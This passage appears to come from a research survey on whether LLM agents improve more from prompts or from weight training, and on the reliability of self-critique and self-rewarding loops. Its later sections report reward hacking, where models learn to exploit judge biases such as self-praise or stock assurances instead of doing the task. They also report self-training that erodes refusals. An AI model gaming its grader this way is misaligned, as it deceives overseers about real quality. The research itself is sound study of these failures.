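Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 over six benchmarks with the original prompts, 48.9 after GRPO training and 54.9 with prompts optimized by GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GEPA used most of its attempts to choose between prompts, and reached its best results with only 79 to 737 training attempts. Its largest lead was on HotpotQA, where it scored 62.3 and GRPO scored 43.3. GRPO scored higher on the mathematics contest AIME 2025, with 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0.

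The rewritten prompts that Agrawal and colleagues developed with Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points.

These results combine the effect of the written reflection with the effect of testing each new prompt. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) helps separate the two, using a search modelled on GEPA in which Qwen3.5-9B both performed the tasks and rewrote its own prompt. Averaged over five datasets, the original prompt scored 45.9%, and prompts that the model rewrote after reading its failures scored 53.9%. In another version, the model rewrote the prompt without seeing any attempts, and the program kept a new prompt only if it beat the old one on three examples and did well in validation. That version scored 50.4%, so it achieved more than half of the improvement without any critique of the model's behaviour.

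The remaining advantage came from one mathematics dataset, where prompts based on failed attempts raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, those prompts gained an average of 1.5 points, while prompts written without seeing any attempts gained 2.5. Each figure comes from a single search, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, a good result from reflective prompt rewriting is not by itself evidence that the reflections were accurate.

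*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the same text adventure game repeatedly. After each game, a second model reads the full record. It rewrites the agent's prompt, stores actions that earned points, adjusts settings such as the randomness of the agent's choices, and revises a small program that summarises progress. Over six games, the agent earned on average 47% of the available points, compared with 30% for an agent that trained with GRPO after each game.

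That comparison also used different models for the two methods. The EvoTest agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with OpenAI's o3 reviewing its games, while GRPO trained Qwen3-32B. In a test on three games with Qwen3-32B in every role, EvoTest scored 35% and GRPO 31%, though GRPO did better on one game. Replacing only the reviewer with the stronger o3 raised EvoTest's score to 40%, a gain about as large as its earlier lead over GRPO.

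### Training wins when the lesson is a habit

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) found a large advantage for training. Its agent, based on Qwen3-8B, must obey several rules in its system prompt while another model plays a user who tries to make it break them. The agent goes through 100 scenarios in sequence, each with its own combination of rules, and the model playing the user changes its approach as it goes. A program checks whether the agent obeyed every rule.

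| Method | Success after all scenarios (%) |
|---|---:|
| No adaptation | 27.2 |
| Verifier's feedback in context | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9 |
| PPO | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 75.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO, both reinforcement-learning methods, received only a pass or a fail for each response. SDPO also used the verifier's text feedback. The context version kept feedback from earlier scenarios in the prompt, up to 20,000 tokens.

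That feedback contained little that the agent could look up and reuse. Most of it was a standard statement that the agent had or had not obeyed, and that its system instructions take priority. The specific rules changed with each scenario, but the habit of obeying them under pressure carried over. The agent already had an instruction to do this in its prompt, and repeating the instruction did not help, but training on it did.

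SDPO succeeded in Fallah and colleagues' experiments, but in Mirtaheri and colleagues' it left the agent slightly worse than no adaptation. One reason may be that the teacher reads different information in each. Fallah and colleagues tell the teacher to follow every rule, which is good advice in all 100 scenarios, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues show it a successful attempt at the same task when one is available. A teacher that already has the answer has less need to explore or check, and the student may learn to skip those steps too.

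The amount of training also differed. Fallah and colleagues kept each attempt available for training for up to 50 updates. When they discarded attempts after one update, SDPO's final success rate was 45.3%, still well above the result with feedback in context. However, this suggests that a weight-update method can look poor just because it has made few updates.

### Different limits in different domains

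*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared changing a model's weights with changing its harness, meaning the prompts and the code that runs the tools, selects what the model sees and controls when the model stops. Which worked better depended on the domain. The weight training taught small Qwen models to imitate their own successful attempts. For the harness, Claude Opus 4.7 read records of past attempts and proposed new versions. The WHALE method alternates between the two kinds of change.

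| Domain | Harness only (%) | Weights only (%) | Prompts and weights (%) | Full harness and weights (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions answered by search | 38.3 | 38.3 | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Contest mathematics | 0.4 | 15.4 | 17.9 | 24.8 |
| Chess puzzles | 19.8 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 29.8 |

Improving the harness and training the model led to equal scores on the search questions, but improving the harness took about 31,000 attempts and training took 530,000. The original harness returned a single short passage for each search. The improved harness returned more useful material, which raised the share of attempts that found a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%. Training alone raised this share only modestly, because the model writes the search query but the harness controls how many documents come back.

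In mathematics, the 2-billion-parameter model reached its length limit in 96% of attempts, so it usually gave no answer. New instructions and turn limits did little to change this, but training the model on its own successful attempts reduced the share to 31%. After a little training, changes to the harness also became more effective. One short search for harness changes raised the share of answers in the required format by 3.5 percentage points in 4,608 attempts, compared with a gain of 0.6 points in 46,080 attempts without training.

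These results are less informative about critiques than about the code around a model, as the column for prompts and weights shows. On search questions, adapting the weights together with only the prompts did worse than either full route alone. Kim and colleagues chose the best point in every run by its score on the test questions, which makes all the figures somewhat too high.

### Why the results disagree

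The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | What the context route used | How the weights learned | Better route alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Whole past attempts | GRPO or SDPO | Context |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Prompts rewritten after reflection | GRPO | Context, on five of six benchmarks |
| He and colleagues (matched models) | Qwen3-32B | Rewritten prompt, memory, settings and code | GRPO | Context, narrowly |
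| Fallah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Standard feedback from a verifier | SDPO, PPO or REINFORCE++ | Weights |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B and 4B | Prompts and code written by Claude | Imitation of successes | Depends on the domain |

The number of attempts explains part of the pattern. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, so on hard tasks it may need many attempts to get a useful signal. A single success copied into the prompt is available on the next task. This favours adapting through prompts in a short series of tasks, such as the one Mirtaheri and colleagues used. But GRPO still did worse than GEPA after 24,000 attempts, and training did better in Fallah and colleagues' experiment after only 100 scenarios.

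The similarity between tasks also matters, because past attempts are most useful when the next task needs the same facts. A text adventure is the extreme case, since the rooms and puzzles are identical each time and a note can contain the solution. In Fallah and colleagues' scenarios, the details changed and only the general habit stayed the same. When Mirtaheri and colleagues moved an agent's stored attempts to a different environment, results improved on xarray but worsened in AppWorld.

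A model also has to be able to act on what it reads. The 2-billion-parameter model could not keep its mathematical answers short when told to. A weak reviewer writes less useful advice, and in EvoTest, with Gemini as the player, replacing o3 with Qwen3-8B as the reviewer cut the score on one game from 94% to 68%. Model size does not explain all the differences, though, because Agrawal and colleagues and Fallah and colleagues both used models of about 8 billion parameters and got opposite results.

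Feedback quality may be the most important difference, because it often changes along with the choice between prompts and weights. GEPA's reflecting model reads error messages and lists of unmet requirements, while GRPO receives one number per attempt. Some of GEPA's advantage may come from this richer feedback rather than from storing the lesson in a prompt. Fallah and colleagues' results support this. All three of their training methods changed the weights, but the one that used written feedback scored 26 points higher than the better of the other two.

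No study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Based on these factors, an airline might first put facts such as fare codes and tool descriptions in the prompt, and consider training the agent on any habit it fails to keep even when the prompt asks for it.

### Combining the two routes

If a developer uses both routes, the order and timing matter. Kim and colleagues compared WHALE, which alternates between training the model and improving the harness in small steps, with training the model fully and then improving the harness. WHALE scored 48.3% on search questions and 24.8% in mathematics, compared with 43.0% and 15.6% for training fully first. Long training adapts the model closely to a harness that is about to change.

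Very short phases can also fail. When Kim and colleagues allowed only two rounds of harness search between short phases of training on math, the program accepted a harness that had scored well by luck. The model then adapted to that harness, and training became unstable. Another version, which ended each phase when its training score stopped improving, reached 52.8% on search questions, the best result on that task.

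In *JoMoHa* (2026), the model that writes the harness also learns from task results, and joint training again did better than training either part alone.

Another way to combine prompts and training is to train the critic and leave the agent's weights unchanged. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) start with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy performs a batch of tasks, and the other reads the records and writes a new system prompt. The first copy then repeats the batch with that prompt, and GRPO trains the second copy to write prompts that lead to more success. In household tasks and small grid worlds, the trained critic outperformed an untrained one on most types of task that were not in its training. The training gives the critic a general skill at writing advice, and people can still read the advice in the prompt.

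### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the same self-critiques both in the prompt and as training data. Mirtaheri and colleagues store raw records of attempts, and the agent has to work out any lessons itself. Their GRPO agent learns from outcome checks and does not judge its own work. GEPA and EvoTest use written reflection, but they compare it with training on rewards.

Several experiments come close to testing the same self-critique in the prompt and in the weights. Counterfactual Distillation and ACE started from identical weights but generated different lessons, while ReDSI and Reflexion shared an actor and a critic but gave feedback in different forms. Wang and colleagues tested the same text both ways, but it was a prompt written for the task rather than a critique of the model's own mistakes. Mirtaheri and colleagues identify a 2026 study by Harrington and colleagues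 as the closest to theirs. That study compares prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning under one procedure, but it uses curated data and does not combine past experience in the prompt with training.

The missing experiment would start with a model's failed attempts at a set of training tasks. The model would write one critique of each failure, naming the faulty step, why it was wrong and a better action. The researchers would keep this set of critiques fixed and test four versions of the agent on the same new tasks. One version would read the critiques in its prompt, one would train on preference pairs made from them, one would do both, and one would do neither.

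A preference pair leaves out the reason for the mistake, so an agent that reads full critiques would have more information than one that trains on pairs. To separate the effect of that extra information from the effect of storing lessons in the prompt or the weights, another version of the agent should read only what the pairs contain: the situation, the rejected action and the chosen action. The airline agent, for example, would read that it should have looked up the booking instead of cancelling it, but not that the fare was protected.

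The researchers should also rerun each proposed action, remove the critiques that did not lead to success, and repeat the comparison with the rest. This check may matter more for training than for prompting, because an agent can ignore a bad suggestion in its prompt. A comparison that used only checked critiques would not show that difference. As a control, they should test both training and prompting with critiques of unrelated tasks.

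An equal budget is harder to define. All versions can share the attempts needed to write and check the critiques, but after that, whether training or prompting uses less compute depends on how long the agent stays in use. At least one version of the experiment should also fit all the critiques in the prompt. Otherwise, prompting could perform worse because the program retrieved the wrong critique, even if the agent would have used the right one well.

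The test would need to be larger than most of those described here. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 55% requires about 1,600 independent attempts for each version. Repeated attempts at one task provide less information than attempts at different tasks, so 100 tasks with 16 attempts each would not be enough unless results varied little between tasks.

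## When the critic is the same model as the actor

A model that chose a bad action because it misunderstood a rule may misunderstand the same rule when it reviews the attempt. Whether its critiques can still improve it depends on how similar the critic and the actor are, and on what information the critic has that the actor lacked.

### Degrees of sameness

The actor and critic are most closely linked when they share one set of weights throughout training. Every step that changes how the airline agent handles cancellations also changes how it judges the next one. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) made this arrangement well known. A developer can instead freeze a copy of the model and use it as the critic while the actor trains, as Agent Q does. The frozen critic starts with the actor's blind spots, but its standards do not shift. *Reinforcement Learning with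 Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the self-rewarding method to use a frozen judge, so a model described as "self-judging" may have either a live or a frozen judge.

Another model from the same family is a more distant critic, and a model from another developer, like ReDSI's reflector, is more distant still.

The critic's judgment also depends on the information it receives. Suppose the airline agent has cancelled a ticket. A critic given only the request and the cancellation has no more information than the actor had. The rest of the conversation may show that the fare was protected, and an outcome check shows that the final database was wrong. A critic with the actor's own weights and all this information may judge the cancellation better than an unrelated model given only the request.

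*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks sources of feedback from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, the results of running code, learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. The survey finds the strongest self-improvement near the top of this ranking, though it calls this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. In one experiment it describes, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of change between versions fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round restored progress.

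### Why a model may judge better than it acts

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A person can check a completed sudoku just by looking for repeated digits, but filling in the grid takes search. An agent's critic also has the advantage of reading what happened after each action.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, a different group from the developers of ETO, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of answers from a model $f$. A verifier $g$ scores the answers, and $f[w_g]$ is the distribution of answers after giving more weight to those with high scores. The gap is

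$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

Suppose the airline agent looks up the booking in 30% of attempts and cancels at once in the other 70%. If the critic accepts 80% of the lookups and 20% of the cancellations, lookups make up 63% of the accepted actions, a gap of 33 points from the original 30%. If it accepts 80% of both, the gap is zero. If it accepts a higher percentage of cancellations than of lookups, the gap is negative, and imitating the accepted actions would make the agent worse.

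The gap determines how much one round of self-training can raise a model's score, provided the trained model faithfully reproduces the accepted answers. Better formatting can raise the score further, as it did in the first round for two of the models Song and colleagues trained.

The effect of self-filtering varied widely between tasks. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model answered 41.5% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgments changed this by less than one point. Recognising a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17.0 points. Checking a sudoku grid is easy in principle, but a model still has to be able to do it, and the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing from filtering on these puzzles.

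An agent's mistakes can resemble those made on either task. If the airline agent has never seen the cancellation rule, reviewing its attempt may help as little as it does on trivia. The agent is more likely to find its error on review if the rule and the fare were both in its context and it overlooked one of them.

The gap grew when Song and colleagues used a more capable verifier and shrank when they used a more capable generator, whose mistakes were harder to detect. Combining different ways of asking the same model also increased the gap. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, two ways of asking gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points, and keeping only the answers that passed both gave 7.7. Some of a critic's errors therefore come from how the question is asked, and a developer can reduce them without changing the model.

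### Sharpening and the ceiling on self-improvement

A model can check its own answers without writing a critique. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses majority voting, which selects the most common of several answers. On three test sets, the selected answers were correct more often than individual answers, so a model could improve by training on its own majority answers. But voting helps only where the model is already right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If the airline agent chooses a lookup 30% of the time and otherwise cancels, the lookup wins a majority of five samples only 16% of the time.

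*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes this kind of training as sharpening. The model scores its own responses, for example by its confidence in them, and training shifts probability towards those that score highest. This can help because a model may give a high score to a good response that it rarely produces, and searching through every possible response takes too much computation. Training makes such responses more frequent, so the model no longer has to search for them.

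The theory implies that sharpening can at most make the model always give the response it already rates highest. If the airline agent rates lookups above cancellations, the share of lookups could rise from 30% to nearly 100%. If it wrongly rates cancellations higher, that share could fall to nearly zero. The limit can rise if the environment supplies facts that the weights do not contain, such as the fare on a booking record.

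The generation-verification gap, in contrast, limits how much the model can improve in a single round, and it can change as the model trains. In Song and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts also fell. The models had become more consistent but lost some correct answers that they used to produce occasionally.

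### Random mistakes and repeated mistakes

A critic does not have to be perfect for training to work. Suppose it compares a better action with a worse one many times and labels the pair wrongly with probability $e$, independently each time. If $m$ is the DPO margin in favour of the better action, the expected loss is

$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative of this loss is $\sigma(m)-(1-e)$. Setting it to zero gives the margin at which training settles:

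$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

For $e=0.2$, the margin is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, which is positive, so training still favours the better action. With $\beta=0.1$, this margin multiplies the odds of the better action by about a million. The margin reaches zero only when half the labels are wrong.

More labels per comparison help when the errors are random. If 20% of labels are wrong, the majority of five labels is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 25 less than 0.1% of the time. With only one label per comparison, a large model might memorise the wrong ones, unless it learns from similar comparisons elsewhere in the data.

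Now suppose the airline allows any passenger to cancel a delayed flight, but the critic lacks this information. It labels ordinary cancellations correctly but always labels refusal as the better response when a flight is delayed. For delayed flights, $e=1$ and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ becomes more negative. Training steadily pushes the agent towards refusing these passengers, and more examples of delayed flights only add more wrong labels.

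If delayed flights make up 20% of the data, this critic is right 80% of the time overall, the same as the critic that makes random mistakes. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish the two, so developers have to measure the error rate separately for each kind of situation.

The calculation treats delayed and ordinary flights as separate problems. A language model uses the same weights for both, so correct labels for ordinary flights could offset some of the damage from the wrong labels. The wrong labels could also make the agent refuse other passengers.

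A critic that shares the actor's weights is more likely to repeat the actor's mistakes because both lack the same facts. The actor refuses the passenger because it does not know about the exception for delays, and the critic approves the refusal for the same reason. Sampling several critiques can remove a careless mistake, but every sample will probably lack the same fact. An unrelated model also makes mistakes, but is less likely to make them in the same situations as the actor. Chen and colleagues also cite work showing that rewards tied to a model's confidence give too much credit to its most confident mistakes.

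### Whether models favour their own answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from other sources. It is hard to measure because a model that answers a question badly may also be a poor judge of other answers to that question.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two effects with a control. They take questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and measure how often the judge prefers its own. They then replace the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and repeat the comparison. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the bias that earlier methods had measured remained.

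Some larger models still showed a clear effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models'. That result comes from only 50 questions.

For training, the uncorrected 62.0% matters more than the difference, because the label is wrong whether the cause is favouritism or poor judgement. An error rate of 62% would give a DPO margin of −0.49, so training would favour the wrong answer. The comparison is inexact because self-training usually compares two answers from the same model, and the average may not reflect individual questions. But these errors occur on the questions the model answers badly, where it most needs a reliable critic.

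Using a different model from the same family as the critic may not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did, and it favoured answers from other models in its family by about the same amount. The bias appeared when the models' names were hidden, and showing them reduced it by only about 8%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, and that self-preference is linked to how predictable a judge finds a text. A judge could therefore favour its own work without recognising it.

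In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, to remove writing style from the comparison. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. But labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. A reflection prompt usually tells an agent that it is reviewing its own attempt, which might make it too lenient. Developers can easily test a prompt that describes the attempt neutrally.

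These studies do not cover agents choosing actions, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists agent tasks as future work. A tool call can vary less in style than a medical answer, so the effect on individual actions may be smaller.

### Why self-rewarding gains level off or collapse

A self-rewarding model writes several answers to each question, scores them, and trains on preference pairs made from the scores. It then repeats the process with the updated weights. This is meant to improve the judge along with the answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added another role, in which the model judges its own judgements.

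Some evidence suggests that a model's skills at judging and producing responses improve together. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) trained a vision-language model to pick the better of two responses, and the model also became better at producing them. However, the training labels came from people and GPT models, so the critic was learning from an outside source.

When a model supplies all the labels itself, progress slows as the generation-verification gap closes. The model may also start giving different answers the same score. In Song and colleagues' tests, every model they examined gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, found that 42.8% of pairs received equal scores on a ten-point scale, so those pairs gave no preference to train on. They then had the judge describe what each answer lacked, and computed the score from the similarity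 between that description and the answer. This reduced ties to 2.0%, but fewer ties do not necessarily mean more accurate scores.

Continued training can also reverse earlier gains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward came from its own answers to questions about the quality of its solutions. The model's accuracy rose at first and later fell sharply, while its reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and drew a "Yes" from the evaluator even when they were wrong. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse. Stopping training early also prevented it but left the evaluator as easy to fool as before.

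Training on more questions can make the problem worse. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), learning on one question affected the answers to others. Above a certain number of questions, the model came to give every question the same answer, so its self-assigned reward approached the maximum while its accuracy fell to chance. Models that started with enough confidence never collapsed, but none of their answers changed, so such a model would also keep any confident mistakes.

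Training can collapse even without a bad critic. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), Chen and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competitive programming raised its success rate from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The reward was a verifiable pass or fail, and two methods for limiting changes to the model did not prevent the collapse. Replacing self-critique with an outcome check therefore removes one source of failure but does not make repeated training stable.

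### The same judge, live or frozen

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the argument about wrong labels in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own judgements of its answers to questions from a safety dataset, and used GPT-5 as an outside judge. At the start, the model's verdicts matched those of GPT-5 84.8% of the time, and GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the model's answers as good. After three rounds of self-rewarding, it rated 92.2% as good.

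The researchers then randomly reversed some of the correct labels. When this lowered initial agreement to 80.6%, three rounds of training improved quality by only 0.3 points. Quality fell by 6.1 points when initial agreement was about 76%, and by 13.3 points when it was 72.1%.

That looks worse than the derivation predicts, because most of the labels were still right. A comparison with a frozen judge explains much of the difference. Both versions shared the first update, after which the judge kept changing with the model in one version and stayed fixed in the other. The changes below are in percentage points, and the figures for the first update are calculated by subtraction.

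| Initial agreement | First update | Next two rounds, live judge | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The first update did little harm when most labels were right, but a great deal when most were wrong. This fits the derivation, which covers a critic with a fixed error rate. Most of the later damage occurred only with the live judge, whose error rate could rise as its weights changed.

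Zhu and colleagues explain how this happens. Let $g_J$ be the gradient of the loss that measures errors in judging, and $g_A$ the gradient used to train the answers. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the judging loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_J \approx -\eta\,\langle g_J, g_A\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and the step improves judging as well as answering. If wrong labels make the answer gradient point against the judging gradient, the step makes the judge worse, and the next labels will contain more errors. The proof covers only one step, so it does not predict when a training run will collapse.

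Freezing the judge does not correct its existing mistakes. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues concentrated training on questions where the judge disagreed most with GPT-5. With a frozen judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 86.6% to 79.1% after one round and was still at only 79.4% after three. The judge in this case is closer to the critic that is always wrong about delayed flights.

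Smaller models may be unsafe to train this way even on ordinary data. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds of self-rewarding, with no altered labels or selected questions. The researchers' remedy is to find the directions in the weights that most affect the judge's verdicts on 16 sample answers, then halve the part of each update that lies in those directions. This raised the final result to 84.4%, still below the untrained model's 88.6%.

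Stranges and Yang also compared a frozen judge with a live one. Training loss fell by 0.0059 with the frozen judge and 0.0033 with the live one. This is weak evidence of better training, because loss also falls when the model fits wrong labels more closely.

### Testing the critic's suggestions

The most direct way to handle an unreliable critic is to try its suggestions and see whether they work. Suppose that in one kind of situation, 60% of the critic's suggestions are worse than what the agent did. Training on all of them would give a margin of −0.41, in the wrong direction. CSO's rule is to keep only the suggestions that turn a failure into a success. If 70% of the good suggestions and 10% of the bad ones pass this test, 28 good and 6 bad suggestions remain out of every 100. The error rate falls to 18%, and the margin becomes $\log(28/6)$, or 1.54.

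The rule does not help if all of the critic's suggestions are bad, because any that pass do so by luck. Rerunning several times would expose most of these lucky passes but take more compute.

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a critic advises a separate model with frozen weights, the actor, during a task and learns from whether the actor succeeds. Advice from a trained copy of Qwen3-4B raised the original model's success rate by 25.3 percentage points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. A critic that starts as the same model as the actor can therefore give useful criticism if it learns from an outside result. The critic's advice also helped larger models, including one from another developer. On tasks that a model can solve in one pass, however, the critic could learn to write the whole solution for the actor to copy.

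A critic that was adequate at the start may miss the new mistakes an actor makes as it improves. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFine, a system for driving and robot navigation that updates its critic for this reason. A second judge monitors the actor by comparing its answers with human annotations. If the actor stops improving, or the critic's scores no longer match the actor's progress, people review selected difficult cases and help revise the critic's criteria.

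On driving, training with the first version of the judge raised the reasoning score from 60.6 to 67.3, but the average error of the best of six predicted paths also rose slightly, from 1.05 to 1.11 metres. With the third version, the reasoning score reached 71.6 and the error fell to 1.03 metres. Each actor started from the same base model and had the same training budget, so the later gains came from the revised judge and the examples it selected, not from longer training.

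### Keeping a judge outside the loop

Even a perfect judge can approve a worse agent if it tests the agent only on familiar tasks. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, address this with SealedLoop. The system trains with its own judge, but a sealed judge decides whether to keep each new version. The training process has no access to the sealed judge's data and cannot adapt to its verdicts. They tested SealedLoop on robots and self-driving cars, not on LLM agents.

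Suppose the training system's judge reports a gain of $\hat\Delta$. Let $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ be the true gain on the data it used, and $\Delta$ the true gain on the sealed data. The overstatement has two parts:

$$\hat\Delta-\Delta = \underbrace{(\hat\Delta-\Delta_{\text{in}})}_{\text{judge error}}+\underbrace{(\Delta_{\text{in}}-\Delta)}_{\text{transfer gap}}$$

In the robot experiments, the robot had to put objects in a basket, and the judge was an image classifier trained on the robot's own attempts. In one round, the classifier wrongly accepted 65 of 196 failures, many of which showed the object held at the basket's edge.

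Replacing this classifier with a general model did not solve the problem. The largest one Huang and colleagues tried accepted fewer failures but missed 31% of the real successes. Its verdicts led to the right decision about which versions to keep in 26 of 38 cases, compared with 35 for the original classifier. A judge unrelated to the actor may avoid repeating the actor's mistakes but still lack enough information about the task.

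Freezing the classifier changed only 7 of 114 decisions. The classifier has its own weights, so training the robot could not damage it directly. When one language model is both actor and critic, training it to act can directly damage its ability to critique.

The driving experiments showed the transfer gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, some policies improved by about 0.05 on their training data but lost between 0.08 and 0.11 in a city they had not seen. A judge that made no errors on the training data would have kept 8 of 15 such policies. An airline agent could fail in the same way if its developer tested every correction on last month's bookings and never on a different set of fares.

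SealedLoop decides whether to keep an update by running the old and new versions under the same conditions and recording the difference in their scores. After each pair of runs, it updates a confidence interval for the average difference. It keeps the new version if the whole interval lies above zero, and the old one if the whole interval lies below zero or the testing budget runs out. The method has at most a 5% chance of accepting a version that is no better than the old one, however often the developer checks the results. In a test on 76 pairs of driving policies whose true differences were known, it accepted 11 of the 12 updates that were improvements and none of the 59 that made the policy worse.

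In a driving system designed to improve steadily, the score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when the sealed judge decided which changes to keep, and to 0.649 when the system's own critic decided. The critic had rejected 10 of 11 real improvements in the first step. Using true scores on the familiar data worked best, reaching 0.689, because in this case the gains carried over to the new city. The sealed judge had discarded the smaller later improvements because its test of them was inconclusive.

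For an LLM agent, the sealed judge could be a set of hidden tasks with outcome checks, drawn from customers and fares that the training data do not cover. Developers would use the results only to decide whether to keep the new weights. If the results also guided the next round of training, they would become part of the loop.

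## Safety risks of self-graded training, and what limits them

An agent that trains on its own model's judgements can become less safe while it gets better at its task. It may learn to get high scores from the critic instead of serving the customer. It may lose safety habits that the training never exercises, such as refusing to reveal another passenger's address. It may pick up a trait of the critic that nobody can find in the training data. These risks have different causes, so a safeguard against one may not reduce the others.

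### Learning to please the critic

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind *When Context Returns*, write a judge's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the developer wants, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls. Suppose the airline agent's critic gives higher marks to conversations that end with "I have checked every rule". The agent can earn those marks by adding the sentence, which is easier than checking the rules.

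Normally $r_{\text{true}}$ can't be observed and a judge's biases are hard to tell apart, so Wang and colleagues planted biases deliberately. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using Qwen3.5-27B to score its responses against a written rubric. A second copy of the judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a chosen feature. They used the score without the bonus as the measure of quality. Each run had one planted bias, and the table gives the training step at which the model began to exploit it.

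| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Answering health questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 |
| A particular format | 301 | Not exploited |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare in those responses for the model to discover them in time. How soon the model exploited the other features depended on how often they already appeared in good answers. It exploited three biases within 120 steps, and early in training the odds of these were about equal in successful and unsuccessful responses. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it, so a run can look healthy for hundreds of steps and still go wrong.

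Training with a bonus for self-praise made the model perform worse than it had before training. On health questions, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. On a test of following instructions, the scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

In these experiments, the judge was a larger model than the actor and the researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the results show how training exploits an existing bias but not how strong a self-critic's biases are. The stock reassurances that Constitutional AI's assistant learned to add are probably an example of such exploitation in ordinary training.

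### How refusals wear away

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise while an agent improves itself, without any attacker. They tested three systems that change their own weights. In Absolute-Zero, one model writes coding problems and solves them, and a Python program checks the answers. They tested it with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. AgentGen trains a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on planning tasks in environments generated by a language model. SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer, practises on tasks chosen in response to its recent failures.

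The researchers gave the Absolute-Zero models harmful requests from several collections, including the 400 in HarmBench and more than 21,000 in SALAD-Bench. They also asked the coding versions for malicious software, and tested AgentGen on 2,000 cases designed for agents. Safety declined in every Absolute-Zero and AgentGen model after self-training. SEAgent became less safe in most categories of risk. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing websites. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute-Zero after every ten steps of a 200-step run and found that its safety declined gradually.

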